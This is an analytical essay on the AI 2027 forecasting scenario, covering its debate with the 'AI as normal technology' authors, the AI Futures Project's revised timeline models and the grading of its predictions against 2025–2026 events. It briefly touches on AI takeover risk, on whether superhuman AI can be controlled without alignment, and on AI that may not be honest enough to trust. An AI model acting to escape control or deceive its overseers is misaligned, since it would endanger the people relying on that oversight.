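- Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so two decades can't be a natural speed limit. AI needs more practice because it learns less from each example, and this could improve.
- Evolution had no reason to make people as good at forecasting as anyone can be. Experts have kept finding better methods, and someone in 1980 might have mistaken television pundits for the limit.
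- Ordinary security works against ordinary criminals. Against an enemy as capable as Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, it is better not to have the enemy at all, which is what alignment tries to achieve.
- Uncertainty about a disaster doesn't justify acting as if it won't happen. Early in 2020, people dismissed a COVID pandemic because it depended on unproven assumptions.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that Alexander "mostly talks past us". He thought the main disagreement was whether AI would rapidly improve itself. They doubted that it would do so soon, but said their argument didn't depend on this, since a better design can't remove obstacles outside the AI. His point about evolution also missed theirs, which was that skilled teams with simple tools could get nearly everything possible from the available data, not that human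 brains were perfect.

They were right about the evolution argument. Alexander's figures on doctors and lawyers also measure how many people use AI, not how much it changes their work. Narayanan and Kapoor had already noted that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Alexander's argument about the scenario's setting was stronger. An AI company can use a new model as soon as it exists, without waiting for hospitals or regulators, so slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't prevent an intelligence explosion inside the company. Narayanan and Kapoor also said openly that they had left military AI out of their analysis, so it can't settle whether an arms race with China would make governments take risks.

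### What the two groups agreed on

Despite all this, Alexander called Narayanan and Kapoor "75% allies", and they worked on a joint statement with his colleagues Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen. Alexander and Dean did not take part. The statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), sets out eleven points of agreement. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini brought the group together and wrote the first draft.

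The most surprising agreement was about the near future. Both sides said AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and cheaper. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it within a decade. They thought it probably wouldn't arrive before 2029. They said AI might master most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but none of them would be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029.

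They agreed on policy too. Nobody has solved alignment, and people shouldn't let current AIs run critical systems on their own. Companies should accept independent audits and protect whistleblowers, and governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. According to Asterisk, which published the statement, the main disagreements were these:

| Question | Authors of *AI 2027* | Narayanan and Kapoor |
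|---|---|---|
| How could strong AGI arise? | Companies automate AI research, and progress then speeds up dramatically | Only through feedback from use in the real world, which limits the pace |
| When? | Medians of 2030 (Kokotajlo), 2033 (Larsen) and 2035 (Lifland) | Not soon; people will outperform AI at many jobs for at least 50 years |
| What do high benchmark scores show? | Some are important evidence about automating AI research | Little about whether AI can do a real job |
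| Can people control very capable AI without alignment? | Probably not once it is superhuman | Other controls will help to manage its effects |

Agreement about the next few years makes the dispute harder to settle, because both views predict much the same events until companies come close to automating AI research. If *AI 2027* is right about what happens after that, people will have little time to act once the dispute is settled. The two groups said they were working on measurements that might distinguish the two futures earlier. Six months later, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) was still asking whether AI is normal.

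### Could the story make itself come true?

Some readers feared that a vivid account of an arms race would encourage one. The worry is plausible, since Axios reports that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*. One critic went further and called it an investor pitch for OpenAI, because in the scenario a company much like OpenAI makes enormous profits just when the real one would otherwise run out of money.

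A footnote in AI 2027 denies any such purpose and says the authors hope the events they describe won't happen. Kokotajlo also left OpenAI because he distrusted it, and a scenario in which AI kills its investors would be an unusual way to attract investment. Harms, who also defended the scenario, agreed that people mustn't assume they have to race. But he thought forecasters should say what they believe, and that people need to understand why racing is dangerous before they can agree to stop.

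The story may have effects the team didn't intend. *Why America Wins* says the team would prefer an international agreement, but it also tells readers who care about the arms race that nothing matters more than enforcing chip sanctions. A politician could easily remember only the second part. Another reader told the team that most people he knew who took the scenario seriously had responded with "hopeless, inert despair". A team member promised recommendations for governments and companies, but the team's full alternative, *Plan A*, came out more than a year later.

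### Do the citations support the claims?

Another critic followed the links in *AI 2027* and accused it of repeatedly misrepresenting its sources. The example came from the March 2027 chapter, in which OpenBrain repeatedly trains new models to match the best answers of older ones. *AI 2027* says that this kind of self-improvement "for general intelligence" had seen minor successes before, and links to an early research paper. Its researchers had tested their method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a small network, and explicitly left complex real-world tasks to future work.

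The critic was right that the linked paper doesn't show self-improvement in general intelligence. At most, it shows that an early version of the method worked on simple problems with clear answers. The scenario depends on much more, because its models learn to judge subjective work well enough to train on it. A commenter replied that no papers from 2027 existed yet, and that the authors probably meant that a better version of the method would appear by then. That is a fair way to read a forecast, but it means the link only shows where the idea came from. The critic said the same fault ran through the whole scenario but gave only this one example, which isn't enough to establish a pattern.

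## Rebuilding the model and revising the dates

On 31 December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its separate timelines and takeoff forecasts with a single model that covers the period from the present to superintelligence. *AI Futures Model* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Brendan Halstead and Alex Kastner, put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the April 2025 models had.

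The new coding milestone is the *automated coder* (AC), an AI that a leading company would choose to keep over all its human software engineers. It is somewhat easier to reach than the superhuman coder (SC) of the original forecast.

### One model in three stages

The old model measured progress in months at the 2024 pace, while the new one uses *effective compute*, the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by a factor for better algorithms and data. If a company trains with four times as much computing power and its methods become three times as efficient, effective compute rises 12-fold. The new model ties AI's abilities to effective compute and calculates its growth separately, so a slowdown in chip spending delays every later milestone.

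In the first stage, AI gradually takes over coding. In the December version, effective compute determines the time horizon, and the stage ends when the horizon is long enough for an automated coder. Automating coding lets researchers try more ideas, but each experiment still needs chips, so extra coding labour helps less and less.

In the second stage, AI takes over *research taste*, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Good taste matters most when chips are scarce. This stage ends with the superhuman AI researcher. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

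The third stage is the intelligence explosion. Whether better taste alone can sustain it depends on two numbers. One, m, is how many times research taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. The other, β, describes how quickly discoveries get harder. In a simplified version of the model, the efficiency of algorithms, S, grows at a percentage rate proportional to taste divided by S^β. If the supply of chips is fixed, taste rises in proportion to S^m, so the growth rate is proportional to

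S^m / S^β = S^(m − β).

If m is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, until progress approaches physical limits. If m is smaller, progress slows unless something else, such as more chips, compensates.

With Lifland's inputs, m was larger than β in 38% of runs. The median run took five years to get from an automated coder to superintelligence, but Lifland himself expected two years and Kokotajlo one and a half. On the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland explained that the model made takeoff too slow because it left out AI's help with designing chips and automating the wider economy.

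### Why full automation moved back

The biggest known reason for the later coding date is that the team now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. For the old model, the team guessed how much faster research would be when a superhuman coder arrived, then drew a curve from the present to that guess. The new model calculates the speed-up from coding labour, chips and research taste, and allows for discoveries getting harder.

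Lifland's old inputs show how much this can matter. Sixteen doublings of 4.5 months each take 72 months at the 2024 pace. AI's help cuts this to about 38 calendar months with the mistaken curve in the published code, or 47 with the curve he had intended. If AI only doubled the pace of algorithmic progress by the end, instead of multiplying it by 8.5, the work would take about 61 months. The doubling is an invented figure, but it shows that a modest change in assumptions can add more than a year. Such a delay can cause further delay, because the team expects chip supplies and the number of researchers to grow more slowly in later years.

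Kokotajlo and Lifland had already revised their forecasts before the new model came out. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had reached the end of 2029 by August 2025. Lifland's moved to 2033 in July, after corrections to the old model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down, and to 2035 in November, after he had seen the new model's early results.

One author admitted that he intuitively expected earlier dates but said he was mostly going with the model. A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog asked why anyone else should trust his thinking if he didn't. Deferring to the model was reasonable if he thought it had fewer faults than his intuition, but he had little reason to be sure of that, given the previous model's history.

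### Faster progress in early 2026

In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. This time the revisions came more from new evidence than from changes to the model. METR had updated its time-horizon tests, and the AI Futures Project added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which continued the fast trend that had begun in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

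Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new doubling time. METR's results support the shorter doubling time, but no test had shown that a one-year horizon would be enough.

The team also saw signs of progress outside the tests. Nine months after its release, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning money at a rate of over $2.5 billion a year. Some researchers at AI companies also kept predicting earlier dates for automated research than the team did. The team gave these predictions a little weight, reasoning that if nobody at the companies had expected an automated coder by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt one would arrive by then.

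A reader asked why Kokotajlo and Lifland still disagreed by two years. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland changed Kokotajlo's inputs to his own one at a time:

| Inputs | Automated coder |
|---|---|
| All of Kokotajlo's medians | June 2028 |
| Lifland's 4.5-month doubling time | October 2028 |
| Lifland's required horizon of 125 years as well | December 2029 |
| All of Lifland's medians | November 2029 |

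Most of the gap comes from the required horizon. Going from one year to 125 years takes about seven doublings, which would add 31 months at a constant 4.5 months each. In the model, progress accelerates, so they add only 14 months. Kokotajlo thinks a less reliable AI would be enough, and he counts the length of tasks differently when many people work on them. He also argues that an automated coder doesn't have to handle the longest tasks at first, as long as it improves fast enough to be ready when it reaches them. Lifland said he didn't fully understand that argument.

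Apart from the inputs, Lifland thought the biggest difference between him and Kokotajlo was intuition. Recent progress in coding agents seemed to Kokotajlo to be leading to an automated coder in 2027 or perhaps 2028, while Lifland's "vibes" were that it would take longer.

### Coding uplift and revenue

By August 2026 the team had become less happy with time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew what horizon an automated coder needed, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagreed strongly about superexponential growth. The team added two other ways of estimating the date, and each author chose how to weight the three.

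They gave the most weight to *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate the part above 1. If the present uplift is u, an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of U, and the part above 1 doubles every d months, the wait is

d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months for the part of the uplift above 1. That part must rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Starting from August 2026, this puts the arrival of the automated coder in May 2028.

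The next table gives the wait in months for other starting points and doubling times, keeping the required uplift at 20.

| Present uplift | Doubling every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 13 | 21 |
| 2 | 15 | 21 | 34 |
| 1.2 | 23 | 33 | 53 |
| 1.04 | 31 | 44 | 71 |

With an uplift of 1.2 and a doubling time of 8 months, the automated coder arrives in early 2031 instead of May 2028. The required uplift matters much less. Using the full model's median of 32 would add only about four months to Kokotajlo's date. The method's main advantage over time horizons is that a large mistake about the required uplift changes the date only slightly.

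The starting point is harder to settle. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. In April 2026, Anthropic's employees put their own uplift at about 4. Greenblatt's private estimate was 1.7 for all research labour, which suggests a higher figure for coding alone. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 is a compromise between these figures.

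The doubling time depends mainly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, who reported an uplift of 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and, about seven months later, 4 with Mythos Preview. The uplift above 1 had therefore grown from 0.25 to 3, which is about 3.6 doublings, or one roughly every two months. But Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend, and correcting for this gave a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo raised his estimate to 5 months because Lifland and Greenblatt thought progress was slower.

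Lifland and colleagues recognised that employees probably overestimate the help they get, but argued that the growth would still be real unless this bias was growing too. Differences between the surveys weaken that argument. The first figure is a median from 30 people chosen for their heavy use of Claude Code, while the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. A trend drawn through these two points could easily be wrong by a month or two per doubling, which would move Kokotajlo's date by four to eight months.

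The other new method uses revenue. Lifland and colleagues compared the leading AI company's annualized revenue with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points, and the leading models were gaining about 15 points a year. The team then guessed what a company's annualized revenue would be when it first had an automated coder.

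They didn't expect tenfold annual growth to last, so they assumed revenue would grow five- to sevenfold a year. At that rate, a company would need 14 to 17 months, rather than 12, to increase its revenue tenfold. In the April discussion on LessWrong, a member of the AI Futures Project had already noticed that the straight-line trend would put Anthropic at $100 billion a year by the end of 2026 and OpenAI at only $60 billion. He found this hard to believe because Anthropic had less computing power. Revenue is easy to measure, but it is a rather indirect measure of coding ability because it also depends on prices and on how many chips a company uses for customers.

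All three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo was "struck" by this, since he had guessed the inputs without calculating what they would produce, and it made him somewhat more confident. But the agreement is weaker evidence than three separate forecasts would have been, because the methods share the same assumptions about chips and research, and the same person chose the inputs for each. The authors acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before choosing his own uplift inputs.

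### Takeoff and the authors' adjustments

The August version also changed the takeoff model. Previously, a better algorithm improved the leading AI as soon as researchers found it. Now the company must first train a new model with it, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. But unpublished tests by P-Zero Research suggested that AI's research taste was improving faster than Lifland had thought, so he slightly raised his estimate of the rate of improvement, which is by far the most important input for takeoff. In April, replacing Kokotajlo's estimate of this rate with Lifland's had lengthened the time from automated coder to superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years.

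Each author then adjusted the results by judgement. Lifland moved his coding date later to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. A similar adjustment in 2025 had given him a date of 2030, which he now thought looked more accurate than his model's. He expected fewer mistakes this time because the team had tested the new model more thoroughly.

Halstead, who published his own forecast for the first time, thought the model was too confident. He lowered its probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. He worried that AI's coding skill might improve faster than its honesty and judgement, so that companies couldn't trust it to work alone. For takeoff, he limited the longest runs because AI would probably help to make more chips, and he gave a quarter of runs a minimum length of six months to allow for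 unexpected delays.

### Back to 2027

The team revised its August forecasts less than three months later. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all the team's forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed progress substantially. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given this a 50% chance before 2029. Rodriguez and Cox interviewed him and reported a similar date for full automation of AI research, the end of 2028.

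The reason was a new estimate from METR, which thought that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the effects of the different causes multiply, AI's part is 2^0.8, or about 1.7. This is a much bigger effect than Greenblatt's earlier 1.7, which was for labour. Experiments also need chips, so making all progress 1.7 times as fast would take a considerably larger increase in labour.

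The estimate is very uncertain. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3, which would put AI's part between 1.2 and 2.4 if its share were still 80%. The estimate also covers only one company. Lifland and colleagues said they had published quickly because the matter was urgent, and that errors in their modelling were possible but very unlikely to change the main conclusions. A single coding mistake in the 2025 model had shifted Lifland's median by nine months. Still, the new estimate is a closer measure than time horizons of what the team wants to forecast.

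### How the medians moved

| Forecast made | Author | Full automation of coding | Superhuman AI researcher | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Jurkovic | 2028 (SC) | – | Second half of 2028 |
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | – | – | 2028 |
| April 2025 | Lifland | 2030 (SC) | – | 2031 |
| July 2025 | Lifland | – | – | 2033 |
| August 2025 | Kokotajlo | – | – | End of 2029 |
| November 2025 | Kokotajlo | – | – | 2030 |
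| November 2025 | Lifland | – | – | 2035 |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo | Late 2029 (AC) | – | December 2030 |
| January 2026 | Lifland | Early 2032 (AC) | – | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Mid-2028 (AC) | – | About mid-2029 |
| April 2026 | Lifland | Mid-2030 (AC) | – | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Slightly earlier than in April (AC) | End of 2028 | – |
| August 2026 | Halstead | Before 2030 (AC) | – | – |
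| November 2026 | The whole forecasting team | – | 2027 | – |

Since December 2025, "AGI" in the team's forecasts has meant top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The April 2026 dates for TED-AI are calculated from the team's statement that these medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

Lifland became more cautious about coding between April 2025 and April 2026. In April 2025 his median for a superhuman coder was 2030. A year later, his median for an automated coder, which is easier to build, was mid-2030.

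The forecasts also differ in what they assume about politics. In August 2026, the team decided to assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, without government intervention to slow it down. Its documents had implied that earlier forecasts allowed for such delays, but some authors had left them out. Nobody can therefore say exactly how much of a change between two rows comes from new beliefs about the technology.

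Until November, more evidence had not brought the two main forecasters closer together. Their median AGI forecasts were about three years apart in April 2025 and four in April 2026. When a reader pointed this out in August, a member of the team agreed it was somewhat concerning.

### Old criticisms and new ones

The new model addresses several of the complaints that titotal and others made in 2025. It no longer needs a date for mastering RE-Bench, and it replaces two models that used the term "time horizon" in different ways. It now derives the effect of AI on research from stated assumptions about labour and chips. Readers can change the inputs on the website to see which matter most, and those who reject superexponential growth can switch it off by setting one number to 1.

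The argument over superexponential growth continued. In the comments on the December model, another physicist called such curves "unphysical". He argued that a programmer's whole career might contain only ten years of actual software engineering, so an AI with a ten-year horizon would already be superhuman. Its horizon could then keep growing exponentially without ever becoming infinite.

Kokotajlo answered with a simple model in which people and AIs both do better with more time. Suppose the AI starts 10 points ahead and a person gains one point an hour. If the AI gains half a point an hour, the person catches up after 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20 hours, which is the AI's time horizon. If the AI gains 0.9 points an hour, its horizon is 100 hours, and at 0.99 points it is 1,000 hours. If the AI gains 1 point an hour, the person never catches up and the horizon is infinite. As the AI's hourly gain rises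 steadily to 1 point, its horizon therefore grows faster and faster, without limit.

The physicist replied that performance doesn't rise in straight lines, because extra computing time usually brings smaller and smaller gains and eventually none. Kokotajlo agreed, but said that curves gave the same general result. He also accepted that an exponential trend with a lower requirement was a reasonable alternative. His example shows how a horizon could become infinite, which many readers had found absurd, but it can't show when the acceleration should start or how strong it should be. METR's finding that this one assumption could move the date by about two decades still applies to the time-horizon method.

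Another reader thought METR's tests understated what AIs could do, because METR gave them only basic software tools. Better tools could divide a long project into small tasks and check each one, so an AI with a fairly short horizon might manage the whole project. A member of the team replied that METR had since compared its setup with others, including Claude Code, and was more confident in its own. He still thought lowering the required horizon a bit would be reasonable.

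Coding uplift avoids most of these problems, but it measures how much faster people work with AI, whereas an automated coder has to replace them. A reader of the August update asked how a speed-up could show that a company was ready to fire its programmers. If AI did 95% of coding almost instantly and people still had to do the other 5%, the work would take a twentieth of the time. The uplift would then be 20, exactly what Kokotajlo requires, but the company would still need its engineers.

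The full model partly deals with this. It assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task, and calculates the uplift at that point instead of fixing it in advance. But it still estimates when AI will be able to do the last tasks from how quickly uplift is growing today. If those tasks are unusually hard, that growth will give little indication of it.

The definition of an automated coder adds to the difficulty because it relies on a choice no company has to make, between keeping all its engineers and keeping all its AI. One reader suggested comparing what companies spend on AI with what they spend on programmers' salaries. The team acknowledged the definition's weaknesses but said the alternatives it had considered all seemed worse.

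## Grading the scenario against events

The AI Futures Project also estimates dates without a model. It compares events with the scenario, works out how fast the world is moving relative to it, and stretches the scenario's remaining dates to match. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) did this in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* in February 2026, and the team repeated it in August.

The team first picks out claims it can check. It gives a written verdict on those without numbers and assigns the rest a pace, where 1 means that events are on schedule and 0.5 means that they are moving half as fast as in the story. OpenAI's valuation, for example, was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The story has $500 billion valuations that June, but OpenAI didn't reach that figure until October. The rise took about six months instead of the story's two or three, a pace of roughly 0.4. A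 member of the team put the pace at 44% in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, and added that the valuation had since caught up.

### The 2025 predictions

Overall progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. Revenue was slightly ahead, with OpenAI earning about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. Computing power was mostly on schedule, though the team guessed that no company had trained a model with substantially more computing power than was used for GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025.

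The scenario's clearest failure was its forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. Its authors expected the top score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, which was about a fifth of the predicted gain. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outsider's review, credited Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 82% in late September and called this "remarkably close", but the three-point shortfall is almost a quarter of the predicted gain. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, which the AI Futures Project helped to write, analyses a survey of other forecasters. They also overestimated progress on the benchmark, expecting 88% by the end of the year when the actual figure was 81%.

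The grade for time horizons depends on which curve counts as the prediction. According to the AI Futures Project, METR's results were moving at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of its 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken graph it published with the scenario. Readers in April 2025 saw the graph, so 0.66 is the fairer grade for the scenario and 1.04 for the model.

AI's help with research got a low grade because the scenario's starting estimate, for early 2025, was too high. The AI Futures Project overestimated because METR hadn't yet published the experiment in which AI tools slowed programmers down. The project's estimate for late 2025 was only about equal to that starting point, so it measured almost no progress, even though AI's help may well have grown during the year.

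The result also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power. The team averaged within each category first and then across categories, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The team preferred the first method because it is more confident about how much computing power companies will have than about how capable the resulting AI will be. This is a good reason, and the method also gave the less flattering result.

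### Converting a pace into a date

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70% to 90%. To turn this into a date, it counts from April 2025 (2025.25) and assumes that the story's automated coder arrives at the start of 2027. At a pace p, the date becomes

2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25)/p.

At 75% of the scenario's pace, the 1.75 years in the story become 2.33, and the automated coder arrives around the end of July 2027, which the team's summary gives as "mid-2027". At 60%, it takes 2.92 years and arrives in early 2028.

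| Pace | Where the figure comes from | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | Lowest average across categories, February | April 2028 |
| 60% | Kokotajlo's slower case, August | March 2028 |
| 65% | Overall result, February | December 2027 |
| 70% | Low end of the range, August | October 2027 |
| 75% | Kokotajlo's main case, August | End of July 2027 |
| 84% | Median of the single predictions, February | May 2027 |
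| 90% | High end of the range, August | March 2027 |

For February, the choice of average alone moves the date by 11 months. The date also depends on which milestone is used. The story mentions an automated coder in January 2027, but its superhuman coder arrives in March, and at a 75% pace that date slips to about November.

The formula also assumes a constant pace. In February the team doubted this because it expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly. A steady 65% pace would have put the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029, and allowing for the slowdown moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The August calculation leaves out this adjustment. Kokotajlo was still impressed that the result agreed with his three other methods, and moved his forecast for the automated coder one month earlier because of it.

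Part of the rise from 65% may come from a different list of metrics. In August the team removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing-power predictions for late 2025. It also left out DeepCent's computing budget for lack of data, and began to grade AI's help inside companies separately from help from public models. There was a case for dropping the mid-2025 benchmark score, since it is poor evidence about progress a year later, but it was the worst result of 2025, and dropping the worst result tends to raise the average. Removing the computing-power predictions probably had the opposite effect, since most had been on schedule. The team didn't publish an August figure based on the February list, so nobody can separate faster progress from the change in metrics.

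### Hits and misses in 2026

The team called the chapter for early 2026, "Coding Automation", "very on-point". Outside opinion changed at about the time the chapter is set. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (80,000 Hours, 2026) recounts that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later.

The next chapter, "China Wakes Up", did worse. The team thought it would probably have heard if the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects, so it counted the prediction as a miss. That verdict is less certain under the team's own method, because at a 75% pace, an event the scenario places in mid-2026 isn't due until about December. A weakness of grading by pace is that a forecaster can always describe a wrong prediction as a late one.

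AI 2027 predicted that DeepCent would be about six months behind the best American models. The August update used the Epoch Capabilities Index to put the gap at about seven months and judged the prediction "basically right". An earlier text of the same update by Lifland and colleagues had put the gap at four months and reached the same verdict, noting that the index might understate the gap. Both estimates are fairly close to six months, but the grade stayed the same when the estimate nearly doubled, which suggests that the team hadn't decided beforehand how large an error would count as a miss.

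AI 2027 overestimated the leader's advantage in the American race. It put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but in February the AI Futures Project estimated the real lead at zero to two months. A reader objected that the team hadn't named the leader, and that no company was clearly ahead any more because each was best at different things.

Security also lagged behind the scenario, in which OpenBrain can resist criminal hacking groups and disgruntled employees by mid-2026. The team thought that Anthropic and OpenAI didn't meet this standard because they weren't secure against current AI agents, though they might do better if only the theft of model weights counted.

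The team's largest error was about public concern. In the story, 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem in October 2027, after the whistleblower's leak. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* has no separate row for AI, and the nearest one, on the advancement of computers and technology, was at 1% in autumn 2026. The team wondered whether it had chosen a bad measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year before. Gallup's table rounds to whole percentages, so concern could double from 0.6% to 1.2% and still appear as 1%.

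One reader thought the poll was right and the team was wrong, because people who work on AI mostly hear from others who already care about it. A member of the team agreed that outsiders should trust the poll over the team's impressions if they had no other evidence. He also passed on a suggestion to leave public concern out when calculating the pace, because AI doesn't improve faster when more people worry about it. That makes sense for estimating dates, but it would be a serious omission when grading the story, since public anger helps bring about the October vote.

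### Agents, hacking and Fable

In July 2026 Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that *AI 2027* had predicted "the rise and quick takeover of coding agents in early 2026" and something like the government's fight over Fable, an Anthropic model.

The first claim is mostly fair. AI 2027 had coding agents starting to transform programming in mid-2025 and speeding up OpenBrain's research by early 2026. But "quick takeover" goes further than the text. The early-2026 chapter compares Agent-1 to a scatterbrained employee who does well under careful management, and the AI takes over coding only in March 2027. In its gradings, the team also found the world furthest behind the scenario on claims like the chapter's main number, a 50% increase in the pace of algorithmic progress.

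For Fable, Alexander cited the takeaways he had published on Astral Codex Ten five days after the scenario. He had predicted that AI would scare people with hacking before bioterrorism, because AI was improving especially fast at programming, hackers need no laboratory, and there are more hackers than would-be terrorists. Once AI mastered cyberwarfare, he expected "intense pressure for government to step in". He thought this would hurt open-source AI, and would also hurt campaigners for a pause because nobody would want to fall behind China's automated hackers. He expected AI companies to end up in the same category as uranium miners, but not to be fully nationalised. One benefit he saw was that governments would already have some rules in place by the time AI could help make biological weapons.

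This was a good prediction about governments, but Alexander had presented the list it came from as his own opinions, which his colleagues didn't necessarily share. The nearest event in the scenario comes in February 2027, when officials see Agent-2 and care most about its hacking abilities. Somebody suggests nationalising OpenBrain, but the President settles for stricter security terms in its military contract. The real dispute came at least seven months earlier.

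The order in which the dangers emerged is less clear than Alexander suggests in his summary. By February 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had both raised their official risk levels for biological weapons, while the team still wasn't sure how well AIs could hack without human help. So the companies were alarmed about biology first, even if the government got involved because of hacking. "Intense pressure" is also vague enough to fit many disputes.

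### The late-2026 chapter

In the chapter for late 2026, AI has begun to take jobs and create new ones, and the market for junior programmers is in turmoil. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found no large effects on employment or GDP by late October. That doesn't contradict the chapter, because trouble for junior programmers might barely affect national totals. Testing the claim properly would require hiring figures for junior programmers and a definition of "turmoil". Two other claims need much less interpretation: the stock market rises 30% in 2026, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington.

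Revenue grew faster than in the scenario. Todd compared Anthropic's actual revenue of about $65 billion a year with the $38 billion a year that the scenario's largest company earns in September 2026. Anthropic had already passed the scenario's end-of-year figure of $55 billion. Revenue growth that the scenario spread over 21 months took about 17, which is at least 1.2 times the scenario's pace.

AI's contribution to research may also have caught up with the scenario, in which AI makes algorithmic progress 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR's estimate in November implied that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. Since algorithms account for only about half of that progress, they would have to improve about 2.4 times as fast to produce that result. METR's range for the overall speed-up is wide, so the figure for algorithms could be anywhere from about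 1.5 to 3.8, which includes the scenario's 1.9. Only three months earlier, the team had graded AI's help with research as far behind schedule.

Research taste also progressed quickly. Halstead reported preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at choosing experiments, on tasks with checkable answers. In the scenario, Agent-2's research taste in January 2027 only matches that of an OpenBrain scientist at the 25th percentile. The standards differ, but the result doesn't suggest that real progress is behind the scenario's. By November, Croxton (2026) had reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as the next year.

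Time horizons, by contrast, seem to be growing more slowly than the team projected. At an 80% success rate, the central run of its 2025 model reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Todd had predicted six hours and thought in October that this was on track. If so, the model was too high by a factor of 20, or more than four doublings. February's pace of 1.04 did not reveal this gap. The team had warned that long horizons would become hard to measure, so part of the gap may come from the tests. But if AI is speeding up research as much as AI 2027 described, even with horizons this short, the scenario was right about the speed-up for partly wrong reasons.

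### Kokotajlo's earlier record and two bets

Readers had little besides Kokotajlo's 2021 post to judge the team by when the scenario came out. Alexander wrote in his launch post on Astral Codex Ten that someone who missed the date on the 2021 post might take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. The scenario's website lists four successes: AIs that reason step by step, AIs that improve by using more computing power when they answer, broad American controls on chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million. The same passage says the 2021 post "got many things wrong" but doesn't name any of them.

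Four correct predictions, all made more than a year before ChatGPT, are impressive, but nobody can calculate a success rate without also counting the misses. The post also ended before the point where AI automates its own development. His record is therefore good evidence for the scenario's chapters on 2025 and 2026, but much weaker evidence for those on 2027.

The team also made public bets, with Diego Basch at even odds and with Jan Kulveit at 8 to 1. Each side of an even bet should think it has more than a 50% chance of winning, but at 8 to 1 the side staking the smaller sum needs only a chance above about 11%. Bets have an advantage over the team's gradings because the other side has money at stake and a reason to argue about the terms before the result is known.

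### What an outside grader would change

The team was sometimes strict with itself. It chose the lower average in February and graded SWE-bench more strictly than the outsider who had checked it. Its written verdicts are more lenient. For example, AI 2027 predicted that coding agents would take instructions through Slack or Teams. The team found that neither was especially widely used for this, but decided that the "spirit" of the prediction was right. It also marked a long description of how companies train AI as correct, while admitting that the description was already true in April 2025.

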